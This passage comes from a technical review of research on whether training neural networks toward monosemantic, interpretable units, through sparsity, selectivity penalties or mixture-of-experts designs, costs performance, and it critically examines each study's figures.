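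The number of neurons needed could still be impractically large. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return some idealised set of features, but they also consider that features may form continuous families with no definite number of members. In that case, a language model would never have enough neurons. They don't report how wide their sparse models were or whether widening them helped, so their experiments don't settle the question.

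Better evidence comes from models with many more units. In Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, the units are codes, vectors that the network picks from a long learned list to replace a layer's activations. They trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine with 100 states, then fine-tuned it with one active code per codebook and 10,000 codes to choose from. Codes for particular states identified them with 97.1% precision on average, against 70.5% for the best neurons. So units that fire one at a time can become quite specific under a loss that includes cross-entropy, at least when there are far more units than features. (The training also penalised the squared error between the codes and the activations they replaced, which may have helped.)

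The constraint still raised the loss from 1.179 to 1.269 and reduced the share of generated transitions that were valid from 97% to 64%. With 16 active codes per codebook, the loss was 1.183. For language, Tamkin and colleagues used at least eight active codes. A 410-million-parameter model with codebooks on its attention heads reached a loss of 2.74, slightly worse than that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

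Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, instead trained models from scratch, keeping only the 64 largest activations in the hidden state of every layer except the last two. Individual units responded to a narrower range of tokens, but in a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 14.96, a loss increase of 0.24 nats. An ordinary model with only eight layers did better, at 14.67. Accuracy on the easier ARC science questions dropped from 56% to 31%, not far above guessing, though Takahashi and colleagues describe the damage as modest.

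The most favourable result so far comes from *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on a token. To score a neuron, a language model described it from the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The average accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width. Chance is 50%. To match the smaller ordinary model's loss, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer.

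This is hard to reconcile with the view that sparse training on cross-entropy can't yield readable neurons, but it doesn't establish that the neurons are fully monosemantic. The test passages over-represent strong activations, so the tests could miss a second meaning that appears when a neuron is weakly active. Scoring neurons one at a time can't reveal codes spread over several, and eight active neurons out of 8,192 allow about 5 × 10²⁶ combinations. However, Korznikov and colleagues found that a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, which makes the combinations much easier to inspect. Children's stories also have a small vocabulary and few topics, so a model of ordinary text would probably need many more neurons to have one for each feature.

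## Training penalties that push units toward or away from single concepts

Adding a penalty to the training loss is a more direct way to influence what each neuron responds to than limiting how many neurons are active. The penalty is based on a score of how specialised each unit is, and it can favour higher or lower scores. Jermyn and colleagues' score requires a list of the network's features, which nobody has for a real network, so researchers have used substitutes that they can compute during training. Of four groups that tried this, each with a different measure of specialisation, two reported better performance when units became less specialised and two when they became more specialised.

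### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used the class labels of the images. For each unit, they computed the average activation for each class and then a class-selectivity index,

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the average over all other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

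The training loss was the usual cross-entropy minus α times the average selectivity index, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. The average covered every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective for classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained three networks from scratch, with 20 runs for each value of α. They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small images in 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a variant of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. The table shows the results of discouraging selectivity.

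| Network | Average index without penalty | Average index with penalty | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | no detectable change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16 variant | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16 variant | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

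Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest α tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 52% to about 25% at α = 5, and ResNet20 had lost 5 points by α = 0.7.

Leavitt and Morcos checked several other explanations for these losses. In ResNet20, strongly promoting selectivity left many units that never fired. Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which passes a reduced signal for negative inputs, left no such units, but accuracy still collapsed. They also checked whether units were getting a high index by firing on very few images, but most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of images at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped.

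To test whether training against selectivity had merely rotated the networks' representations, as in the earlier cat-and-car layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units. Even these became less selective as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had done more than rotate the representations.

### A class is not a concept

Class selectivity differs from monosemanticity because one feature can be useful for many classes. The table gives the class selectivity index for three hypothetical units in a CIFAR-10 network, each with an average activation of 1 for the classes it responds to and 0 for the rest.

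| What the unit responds to | Classes that activate it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | Cats, deer, dogs and horses | 0.50 |
| Cat faces and ships' hulls | Cats and ships | 0.80 |
| Antlers and a type of grass seen only behind deer | Deer | 1.00 |

The fur unit is the only monosemantic one, and it has the lowest index. Pushing the index up would replace it with separate fur detectors for cats, deer, dogs and horses. That would waste units, and early layers may not have enough units to do it. ResNet18's first layers have 64 feature maps for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, so if each map served a single class, at least 136 classes would have no feature map.

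The drop in performance from encouraging class selectivity therefore doesn't show how much making units monosemantic would hurt performance. A network with separate units for edges, fur and wheels would incur the same penalty as one whose units each mix unrelated features, if the units in both networks responded similarly to the classes.

A shortage of units can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. Accuracy also fell when Leavitt and Morcos encouraged selectivity only in the last three convolutional layers, where ResNet18 has 512 feature maps. Features shared between classes may still be useful in those layers, or the penalty may interfere with training in some other way.

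The gain from discouraging selectivity may also have come from reduced overfitting. Test accuracy depends on how well a network generalises as well as on how much it can represent, so the penalty could have raised it even if the training data became harder to fit. ResNet18 had plenty of opportunity to overfit, because it saw each training image 90 times and had only about 450 images per class. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test whether a different regulariser, such as stronger weight decay, would have produced the same gain.

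### Fine-tuning units to respond to similar images

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, report higher accuracy from pushing units toward single concepts. Their measure, MonoScore, comes from earlier work and doesn't need class labels. A separate, frozen image model converts each picture *n* into a vector **h**ₙ of length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors indicates how similar the pictures are. If *a*ₙ is a unit's activation on picture *n*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its score is

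MonoScore = Σₙ<ₘ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ(**h**ₙ · **h**ₘ) / Σₙ<ₘ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ.

The score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly the unit responds to both. Suppose two pictures of horses have a similarity of 0.9, and a picture of a ship has a similarity of 0.4 to each. A unit that responds fully to the horses and not at all to the ship scores 0.90. If it also responds to the ship at 20% of full strength, its score falls to 0.76, and if it responds fully to the ship, its score falls to 0.57. The score therefore depends partly on weak activations, which the people rating SoLU neurons mostly didn't see.

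Comparing every pair of pictures would be too slow during training. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues avoid this with the identity

Σₙ<ₘ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ(**h**ₙ · **h**ₘ) = ½(|Σₙ *a*ₙ**h**ₙ|² − Σₙ *a*ₙ²),

and a similar one for the denominator. Both need only running totals, which cut the time for 65,536 pictures from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. The training loss is then cross-entropy plus λ times one minus the average MonoScore in the batch.

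The experiments fine-tuned two pretrained models, ResNet-50 and the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The baseline used cross-entropy alone. The table gives its accuracy in percent and the change in percentage points at each λ.

| Model and dataset | Baseline accuracy | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.07 | λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.34 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.59 |
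| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 98.26 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.05 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.07 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 78.45 | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 98.09 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 88.04 | +0.28 | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.33 |

With the penalty, 7 of the 24 results are below the baseline, although Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call the gains consistent. The largest gain is 0.59 points, for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the three weaker penalties slightly lowered accuracy. The other gains are small enough to be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is about 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100. The results have no error bars, and choosing the best of four λ values and then reporting its accuracy on the same images exaggerates the gain.

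The penalty also constrains very little of the network. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied it to the model's existing last layer, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high. They therefore inserted a new linear layer just before the classifier and scored only its outputs, so all the earlier layers could remain as polysemantic as before.

The paper doesn't mention an activation function between the new layer and the classifier. If there is none, the choice of coordinates between the two is arbitrary, as in a word embedding, and choosing more readable ones need not reduce performance. The network also has to separate the classes at this layer anyway. The example units for CIFAR-10 respond to horses, frogs and dogs, which are all classes in the dataset.

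Some of these units are coherent partly because they rarely respond. The horse unit was active on only 73 images, while the unit with the same rank in the baseline was active on 2,837. CIFAR-10's test set alone has 1,000 pictures of horses, so the horse unit misses more than nine in ten. If the network needs to detect the rest, it has to use other units.

MonoScore can also penalise a unit with a single meaning if its feature occurs in many kinds of images. A unit for stripes might respond to zebras, deckchairs and shirts. Like the fur unit, it would get a low score, because an encoder that compares whole pictures would rate these as dissimilar.

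During fine-tuning, the similarities came from a frozen CLIP encoder, so the penalty may have passed some of CLIP's knowledge to ResNet-50. That could raise accuracy even if monosemantic units did not help. The ImageNet results fit this explanation, since the gain was only 0.07 points when the fine-tuned model was CLIP itself. On CIFAR-100, however, CLIP gained more than ResNet-50 did.

The same paper gives more direct evidence of a performance loss for sparse autoencoders, which have to preserve the information in a model's activations. With one type of autoencoder on Open Images, the penalty raised the average MonoScore for a supervised vision model's activations from 0.14 to 0.42, while the share of variance the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.68 to 0.65. For CLIP's activations, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.51 and the reconstructed share fell only from 0.786 to 0.781. The reconstructed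 share also fell slightly in most other combinations, though it rose slightly in a few. A stronger penalty could leave many units unusable. For a third image model, nearly 40% of the units had a score of zero at the highest setting.

### Suppressing monosemantic neurons in language models

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. If so, suppressing these neurons might improve smaller models too. Checking directly whether a neuron is monosemantic requires labelled data. During training, Wang and colleagues instead score each activation *z* by its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance:

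φ = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*².

φ is based on the idea that a monosemantic neuron should fire rarely and strongly, but it measures only how unusual an activation is, not how many features cause it. If a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest, φ is (1 − *p*)/*p* when it fires. A neuron for one feature that is present on 10% of inputs scores 9. A neuron for ten unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of inputs, fires on about 1% of them and scores about 99. The polysemantic neuron would therefore be the first target for suppression.

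Wang and colleagues prove that simply blocking monosemantic neurons can make the network more monosemantic. Their method, Reverse Deactivation, instead tries to change the earlier layers so that such a neuron responds less to the input, and the later layers so that they depend less on the neuron. They applied it to at most 100 neurons in a layer while fine-tuning models of up to 88 million parameters, and reported improvements on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

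Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, extended this to training from scratch. They trained models from Pythia, a series of open language models, at three sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Their method, L2E, selects roughly the 2% of activations with the highest φ in the two middle layers and adds log (*z* − *z̄*)² to the loss for each. This pulls unusually large or small activations back towards the mean.

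They compared L2E with an ordinary model and with one that used 20% dropout. The main tests were ARC-Challenge (hard science questions), PIQA (physical common sense) and SciQ (science exams). The table shows the average percent accuracy on these three tests and the percent accuracy on ARC-Easy (easier science questions). The models saw no worked examples before answering.

| Model size | Three tests, ordinary | Three tests, dropout | Three tests, L2E | ARC-Easy, ordinary | ARC-Easy, L2E |
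|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 46.7 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| 410 million | 52.1 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 45.5 | 44.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 56.4 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 50.4 |

L2E gained about one point on the main tests at every size, but at 410 million parameters dropout gained exactly as much. Part of the improvement comes from ARC-Challenge, where all the models scored between 17% and 23%. Guessing among four answers would score about 25%, so gains in this range are weak evidence of greater ability.

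On ARC-Easy, where the models did much better than random guessing, L2E lowered accuracy at every size, and the drop grew from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons act like rote memory, which helps with simple questions but hinders performance on harder ones. The mixed results could also be due to chance. Each test has between 1,000 and 2,400 questions, so sampling error is roughly a point per score, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also gives no cross-entropy losses, so the differences can't be converted into an effective model size.

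It is doubtful that L2E mainly suppressed monosemantic neurons. The paper counts 5,242,880 neurons in one layer of the largest model. That is the model's width (2,560) times its context length (2,048 tokens), so the count apparently treats each coordinate at each token position as a separate neuron. L2E also acts on the outputs of whole transformer blocks. These are part of the residual stream, where features are less likely to align with individual coordinates.

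Wang and colleagues validated φ on neurons that an earlier probing method had identified as monosemantic. The score was much higher when the neuron's feature was present, so φ can detect monosemantic neurons, but it also picks up other activity. In the smallest model, they selected the top 1% of activations, which the method would suppress, and checked how many occurred without the neuron's main feature. The share was 5% for natural languages, 22% for sources of text and 67% for programming languages.

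When Wang and colleagues used the older method, Reverse Deactivation, in training from scratch, it lowered the average on the three main tests by 7.5 points at 70 million parameters, 3.8 at 410 million and 2.0 at 2.8 billion. They explain that the method relies on the selected neurons already doing something useful, which they often don't early in training. A gain from suppressing monosemantic neurons in a finished model therefore doesn't show what will happen if a model has to learn without them.

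### Whether monosemantic neurons become rarer with scale

Both papers by Wang and colleagues rely on the claim that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons. For the 2023 paper, they found a neuron for French in each of three Pythia models and switched it off. This raised the loss on French text much more than on other languages, but the increase was smaller in larger models. For the 2025 paper, they sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the larger models, the feature that activated a neuron most generally had a lower φ, and it stood out less from the other features.

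A larger model might have more neurons for French. Switching one off would then do less harm, even if all of them were monosemantic. Leavitt and Morcos raise the same objection to experiments that remove single units, and it is one reason they changed the training loss instead.

More specific neurons could also look less monosemantic in the sampling test. Wang and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to measure how much a feature stands out. If nine languages are equally common, a neuron that fires on all French text and nothing else is active on 100% of French inputs and 11% of all inputs, so its statistic is 0.89. If 10% of the French inputs are legal text, a neuron that fires on all of those and nothing else is active on 1.1% of all inputs, so its statistic is 0.09. The second neuron is just as monosemantic, but the language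 labels are too broad to show it. Neurons split into more specific ones in larger SoLU models, so the same process could partly explain the measured decline.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute the trend using a measure from earlier probing work. It multiplies a neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. In an idealised layer that arranges *n* mutually exclusive features evenly around a plane, this product equals

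cos(2π/*n*) / (cos(2π/*n*) − 1),

which is 0.33 for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six. A lower product should therefore indicate that more features share the space.

By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than the 355-million-parameter one, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, was less monosemantic than all three. Yan and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity has no clear relationship with model size, and add that differences in training data and methods make such comparisons unreliable.

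Their measure is also flawed, because it treats a strongly negative bias as a sign of polysemanticity. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases, which let them ignore interference in their inputs. The measure may therefore capture how crowded a layer's input is rather than how many features a neuron responds to. Because both sides rely on such indirect measures, the claim that monosemantic neurons diminish with scale remains unproven.

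### Making activations less alike

Yan and colleagues also tested encouraging monosemanticity, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They found that DPO raised their weight-based measure in the earlier layers of GPT-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, it also made the activations for different inputs less similar.

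They took this lower similarity, or decorrelation, as a sign of monosemanticity and added a penalty to encourage it:

‖**ZZ**ᵀ − **I**‖²,

with a weight of 0.0001. Each row of **Z** is a layer's activations for one input, scaled to length 1, and **I** is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every pair of inputs produces activations at right angles. Compared with DPO alone, Yan and colleagues report more varied representations, sparser activations and better preference alignment. One sign of better alignment was a larger reward margin, which is the gap between the rewards that the model implicitly assigns to preferred and rejected responses. DPO trains the model to widen this gap, so a larger margin is a measure of success at that task and doesn't indicate how well the model predicts ordinary text.

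Yan and colleagues base their argument for the penalty on the linear toy model, reasoning that if its features are independent and their directions don't overlap, the activations should be uncorrelated. But uncorrelated activations don't imply monosemantic neurons. In the rotated cat-and-car layer, a cat gives activations of (0.71, 0.71) and a car gives (−0.71, 0.71). These are at right angles, so the penalty is zero even though both neurons respond to both features. Rotating a layer never changes the inner products between its activations, so this penalty can't favour one feature per neuron over any rotation of that arrangement.

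A penalty on similar activations can weaken a perfectly monosemantic layer's representation of features that inputs share. Two French texts should both activate a French neuron, which makes their activations more alike. The network might lower the penalty by responding less to what the texts have in common.

The benefit could instead come from reduced overfitting. During DPO, decorrelation rose quickly and then declined, which Yan and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Their penalty slowed the decline. Researchers already use similar penalties in self-supervised learning to keep representations diverse, without aiming for monosemantic neurons.

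### How the results can have opposite signs

The results of these experiments could all be correct for the measures used and still conflict about "monosemanticity". Suppose a classifier replaces four class-specific fur detectors with a single fur unit. Its class selectivity falls, and so does φ when the unit fires, because fur is more common than any one furry animal. The network is no more polysemantic, and it has three units free for other features. A network could therefore benefit from less selective or more frequently active units and also benefit from monosemantic ones.

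L2E pulls extreme activations toward the mean, while the penalty that Yan and colleagues use makes activations sparser, yet both groups report gains. The L2E group trained models from scratch and tested general knowledge, whereas Yan and colleagues fine-tuned trained models to match preferences. Fine-tuning can reorganise features that the model has already learned, without having to discover them under the penalty.

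Regularisation may account for several of the gains. The image models went through their training data many times, so any regulariser might have helped by reducing overfitting. L2E's models saw about 30 billion tokens, roughly a seventh of their deduplicated dataset, so they had little repeated text to memorise. If L2E's gains are real, they probably come from easier training instead. The dropout baseline shows roughly how much an unrelated change to training can affect performance, but Wang and colleagues tried only one dropout rate in the main comparison.

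*Beyond Interpretability*, an ICLR 2025 paper, reports that monosemantic features make models more robust to problems such as noisy data. This result doesn't measure any performance loss on clean data.

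## Networks built from many small experts

Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model needed many more neurons than an ordinary model with the same loss, but used only a few of them on each token. Mixture-of-experts models make large numbers of neurons practical by running only a few blocks of them at a time. Developers already use these models because they are efficient, and several groups have tried to make the models' units interpretable.

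### Many neurons, few of them running

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer divides its neurons into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and runs only the highest-scoring ones. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

Suppose an ordinary layer reads and writes vectors of 1,000 numbers and has 3,600 neurons. Each neuron has 1,000 input weights and 1,000 output weights, so the layer stores 7.2 million weights and does 7.2 million multiplications per token. An MoE layer could store 360,000 neurons, a hundred times as many, and run only 3,600 of them on each token. It would have 720 million weights, but its neurons would still do 7.2 million multiplications per token.

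The router adds to this. A plain router compares the token with a learned vector for every expert, which takes 1,000 multiplications per expert. A product-key router arranges the experts in a square grid and scores only the rows and columns, using one half of the token's vector for rows and the other half for columns. An expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The table shows how much computation routing takes for the same 360,000 neurons, excluding adding and sorting scores.

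| Experts | Neurons per expert | Experts run per token | Multiplications, plain router | Multiplications, product-key router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,600 | 1 | 0.1 million | 0.01 million |
| 10,000 | 36 | 100 | 10 million | 0.1 million |
| 360,000 | 1 | 3,600 | 360 million | 0.6 million |

With single-neuron experts, a plain router would require 50 times as much arithmetic as the neurons it selects, while a product-key router would add only about 8%.

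Small experts are worth this trouble because large ones waste neurons on duplicate features. If only one block of 3,600 neurons runs on each token, nearly every block needs its own copy of a common feature such as "this is a plural noun". With single-neuron experts, one copy is enough, because the router can combine it with any other neurons that are useful for the token.

### Experts with one neuron each

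Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, used single-neuron experts and removed their activation function. If **z** is the layer's input, its output is

Σ *g*ᵢ(**r**ᵢ · **z**)**w**ᵢ,

summed over the selected neurons. Neuron *i* reads the direction **r**ᵢ and writes the direction **w**ᵢ, and *g*ᵢ is its score from the router. The layer has 16 separate pools of neurons and selects eight from each, so 128 neurons run on each token. By the paper's formula for model sizes, the version with 1.2 billion parameters has 92,416 neurons in each of its ten layers, so about 1 in 720 is active.

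Removing the activation function from an ordinary layer would reduce it to a single matrix. Here the selection prevents that, because tokens that select different neurons pass through different matrices. The scores also depend on the token, so the output contains products of input values even when the selection stays the same. Adding an activation function to the neurons made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse:

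| Activation function | Test perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.19 | 2.90 |
| Swish | 20.64 | 3.03 |
| GeLU | 20.84 | 3.04 |
| ReLU | 21.09 | 3.05 |

Schug concludes that selecting neurons provides enough nonlinearity by itself but doesn't test why adding another nonlinearity hurts. One likely reason is that a ReLU outputs zero whenever a selected neuron's input is negative, which wastes one of only 128 places. A linear neuron can use both signs, but this may make it harder to interpret, since it could represent one feature with positive values and an unrelated one with negative values, like *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the two-feature example.

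In the main comparison, Schug tested the tiny linear experts against two kinds of dense layer, an MoE layer that ran 2 of its 16 experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts. Schug trained models of several sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, at each of four compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Schug reports in the abstract that the tiny linear experts improved perplexity across the budgets, but more cautiously calls their performance competitive in the discussion.

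The training settings came from a search on a dense model, so they shouldn't have favoured the new design. But an MoE layer that runs an eighth of its experts is not very sparse, and a sparser one might have done better. The budgets are also small, the largest being enough to train a dense model with 100 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens.

Schug tested interpretability only on a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories, and looked at the whole set of neurons selected for a token instead of individual neurons. Similar tokens tended to have similar sets. For example, names formed a cluster near pronouns, and the set for "dog" resembled the sets for other animals. But the tokens whose sets were most similar to the one for "wore" had no apparent connection to that word.

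In another test, Schug gave the model a prompt such as "The turtle was" and replaced its router scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction partway towards the other noun's adjective, so the selected sets affect the model's output. None of these tests shows whether a single neuron responds to a single feature. The compute and interpretability results also come from different models, so they don't establish that the larger models are interpretable.

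### 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

Storing so many experts separately takes a lot of memory. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MONET* that a PEER layer with a million experts and a width of 2,048 needs 4.3 billion parameters. A model that uses 1.3 billion parameters per token would need another 103 billion to store its experts.

MONET (Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers) builds each expert from two interchangeable halves. In one version, each layer has 512 bottom halves, which read the input, and 512 top halves, which write the output. Any bottom half can combine with any top half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Another version divides the experts into left and right halves.

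These experts are far from independent, since each part belongs to 512 of them. The layer has only 512 times as many distinct neurons as one expert, which is roughly the number in a dense layer of the same size. MONET therefore increases the number of ways to combine neurons much more than the number of neurons. To make the calculation easier to organise, it runs every part on every token and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero, so it doesn't save arithmetic compared with the dense layer.

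Park and colleagues trained MONET models and dense models with the LLaMA architecture on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives their average percent accuracy on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The MONET results are for the left-right version, which did better than the other version.

| Model | Parameters | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 770 million | 46.3 | 49.2 |
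| MONET | 850 million | 45.3 | 48.5 |
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 48.4 | 51.8 |
| MONET | 1.4 billion | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| Dense | 3.8 billion | 52.0 | 56.7 |
| MONET | 4.1 billion | 51.1 | 55.0 |

The better version of MONET scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower in every comparison despite having 8–10% more parameters. The bottom-top version scored 1.7 to 3.2 points lower. Park and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair for the better version, but even that version consistently performs slightly worse.

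Park and colleagues cite examples as part of their evidence that the experts are monosemantic. One expert responds to names of US states and another to "Bayesian". They contrast the Bayesian expert with one they label "Bay Areas", as a sign that experts distinguish meanings and not just spellings. But in seven of the ten examples for "Bay Areas", the expert fired on the word "Water", mostly in the names of regional water authorities.

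In a version of MONET trained on code, removing the experts most associated with Python reduced the share of Python problems the model solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. The average drop for five other programming languages was 1.1 points. In a general model, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, without reducing average benchmark accuracy.

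These results show that experts specialise by subject, which is useful for editing a model. They are weaker evidence of monosemanticity, because an expert that responds to several unrelated features of Python code would pass the same test. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they illustrated their descriptions of the experts with examples but did not evaluate those descriptions quantitatively.

### A test on chess

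*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares MONET and PEER with other designs on chess, where the facts a model should represent are known. The models learned to predict the next character in written records of games. For each property of the board, such as whether a certain piece is on a certain square, Yang and colleagues found the neuron that identified it most accurately. The coverage score averages these accuracies, and the reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together reproduce the board.

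The paper's own design, MoE-X, has eight experts and runs two at a time. Each expert uses a ReLU so that few of its neurons are active. The router favours the experts with the fewest active neurons, which it estimates from the average and spread of each expert's weights, without running the expert. All the models in the table use the same number of parameters per token.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
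|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| MONET, bottom-top version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Ordinary MoE, 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MONET and PEER have many more experts than MoE-X but scored lower than even the dense model on interpretability. Yang and colleagues suspect the product-key router, because experts in the same row or column share part of their score and can't specialise independently. If they are right, Schug's design could have the same problem. (A SoLU model also did worse than the dense model on all three measures, with a loss of 0.216, coverage of 0.306 and reconstruction of 0.343.)

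MoE-X had two advantages in this test. Its training started from the weights of a trained dense model, so its low loss partly reflects that earlier training. It also has 16,384 neurons in a layer, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. The coverage score uses the best neuron for each property, so a wider layer is more likely to score well even if most of its neurons are polysemantic.

The ordinary MoE model had almost the same coverage as MoE-X. The improvement in reconstruction came mainly from the ReLU, which raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829 without the special router. The ReLU also reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

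Yang and colleagues then trained language models on about 33 billion tokens. On web text, the small MoE-X model had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 Small and 18.36 for an ordinary MoE model. The medium MoE-X had a perplexity of 14.78, compared with 17.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 15.43 for the ordinary MoE. Across four sets of text, the medium MoE-X did better than the ordinary MoE on two and worse on two.

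The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative, because the MoE-X models use about 50% more parameters per token. Yang and colleagues tested the interpretability of 1,000 random neurons using descriptions from a language model. Their method was similar to that of Korznikov and colleagues, but it included passages that activated the neurons weakly as well as strongly. The small MoE-X model did about as well on this test as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the medium model did better.

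### The price compared with an ordinary mixture of experts

A readable MoE model can outperform a dense model and still be much worse than an ordinary MoE model with the same compute. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues provide the clearest example in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026). They trained three kinds of language model on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code, with two runs of each.

MoWE has 768 experts per layer and runs 38 on each token. Each expert reads the whole input but writes to only one of the layer's 768 output coordinates, which no other expert in the layer can use. The ordinary MoE model has the same number of experts with the same hidden size, but each expert can write to all 768 coordinates. MoWE's interpretability is of a different kind from MoE-X's because the units to be interpreted are the output coordinates, not the eight hidden neurons inside each expert.

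To measure each coordinate's specificity, a language model described the coordinate from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then scored how well the description fitted 20 others. It also scored how well a description of a different coordinate fitted those 20 others. If the correct description scores *r* and the other one *q*, the specificity is (*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), which corrects for descriptions so broad that they fit almost anything.

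| Model | Parameters | Multiply-adds per token | Loss (nats) | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 133.2 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| MoWE | 274.2 million | 133.4 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |
| Ordinary MoE | 363.7 million | 137.8 million | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

MoWE has more readable coordinates than the dense model and performs slightly better, with a loss 0.035 nats lower. But its loss is 0.197 nats higher than that of the ordinary MoE. The ordinary MoE improved on the dense model by 0.232 nats, so MoWE loses about 85% of the gain from using experts. At the rate in the SoLU paper, a model with a loss 0.2 nats higher would perform like an ordinary one about a third its size, though that rate comes from dense models.

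The ordinary MoE had 33% more parameters and used 3% more arithmetic, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not most of it. Its two runs also differed by 0.06 nats in training loss, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Mankash and colleagues did not tune the ordinary MoE's number of experts separately, and a better configuration might widen the gap.

Developers who already train MoE models would compare a readable design with those models, not with a dense one. On web text, the small MoE-X model's loss was about 0.06 nats higher than an ordinary MoE's, and the medium model's was about 0.04 nats lower. Changing the neurons inside experts may therefore reduce performance much less than restricting where experts can write, although the two studies measured interpretability differently.

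### Memory, speed and training

Using experts reduces superposition, mostly in exchange for more memory. At two bytes per weight, the ordinary layer with 3,600 neurons takes 14 megabytes, while the MoE layer with 360,000 takes 1.4 gigabytes. MoWE stores 2.6 times as many parameters as the dense model that uses the same compute. Mankash and colleagues didn't train a dense model of 274 million parameters, which might well have had a lower loss than MoWE.

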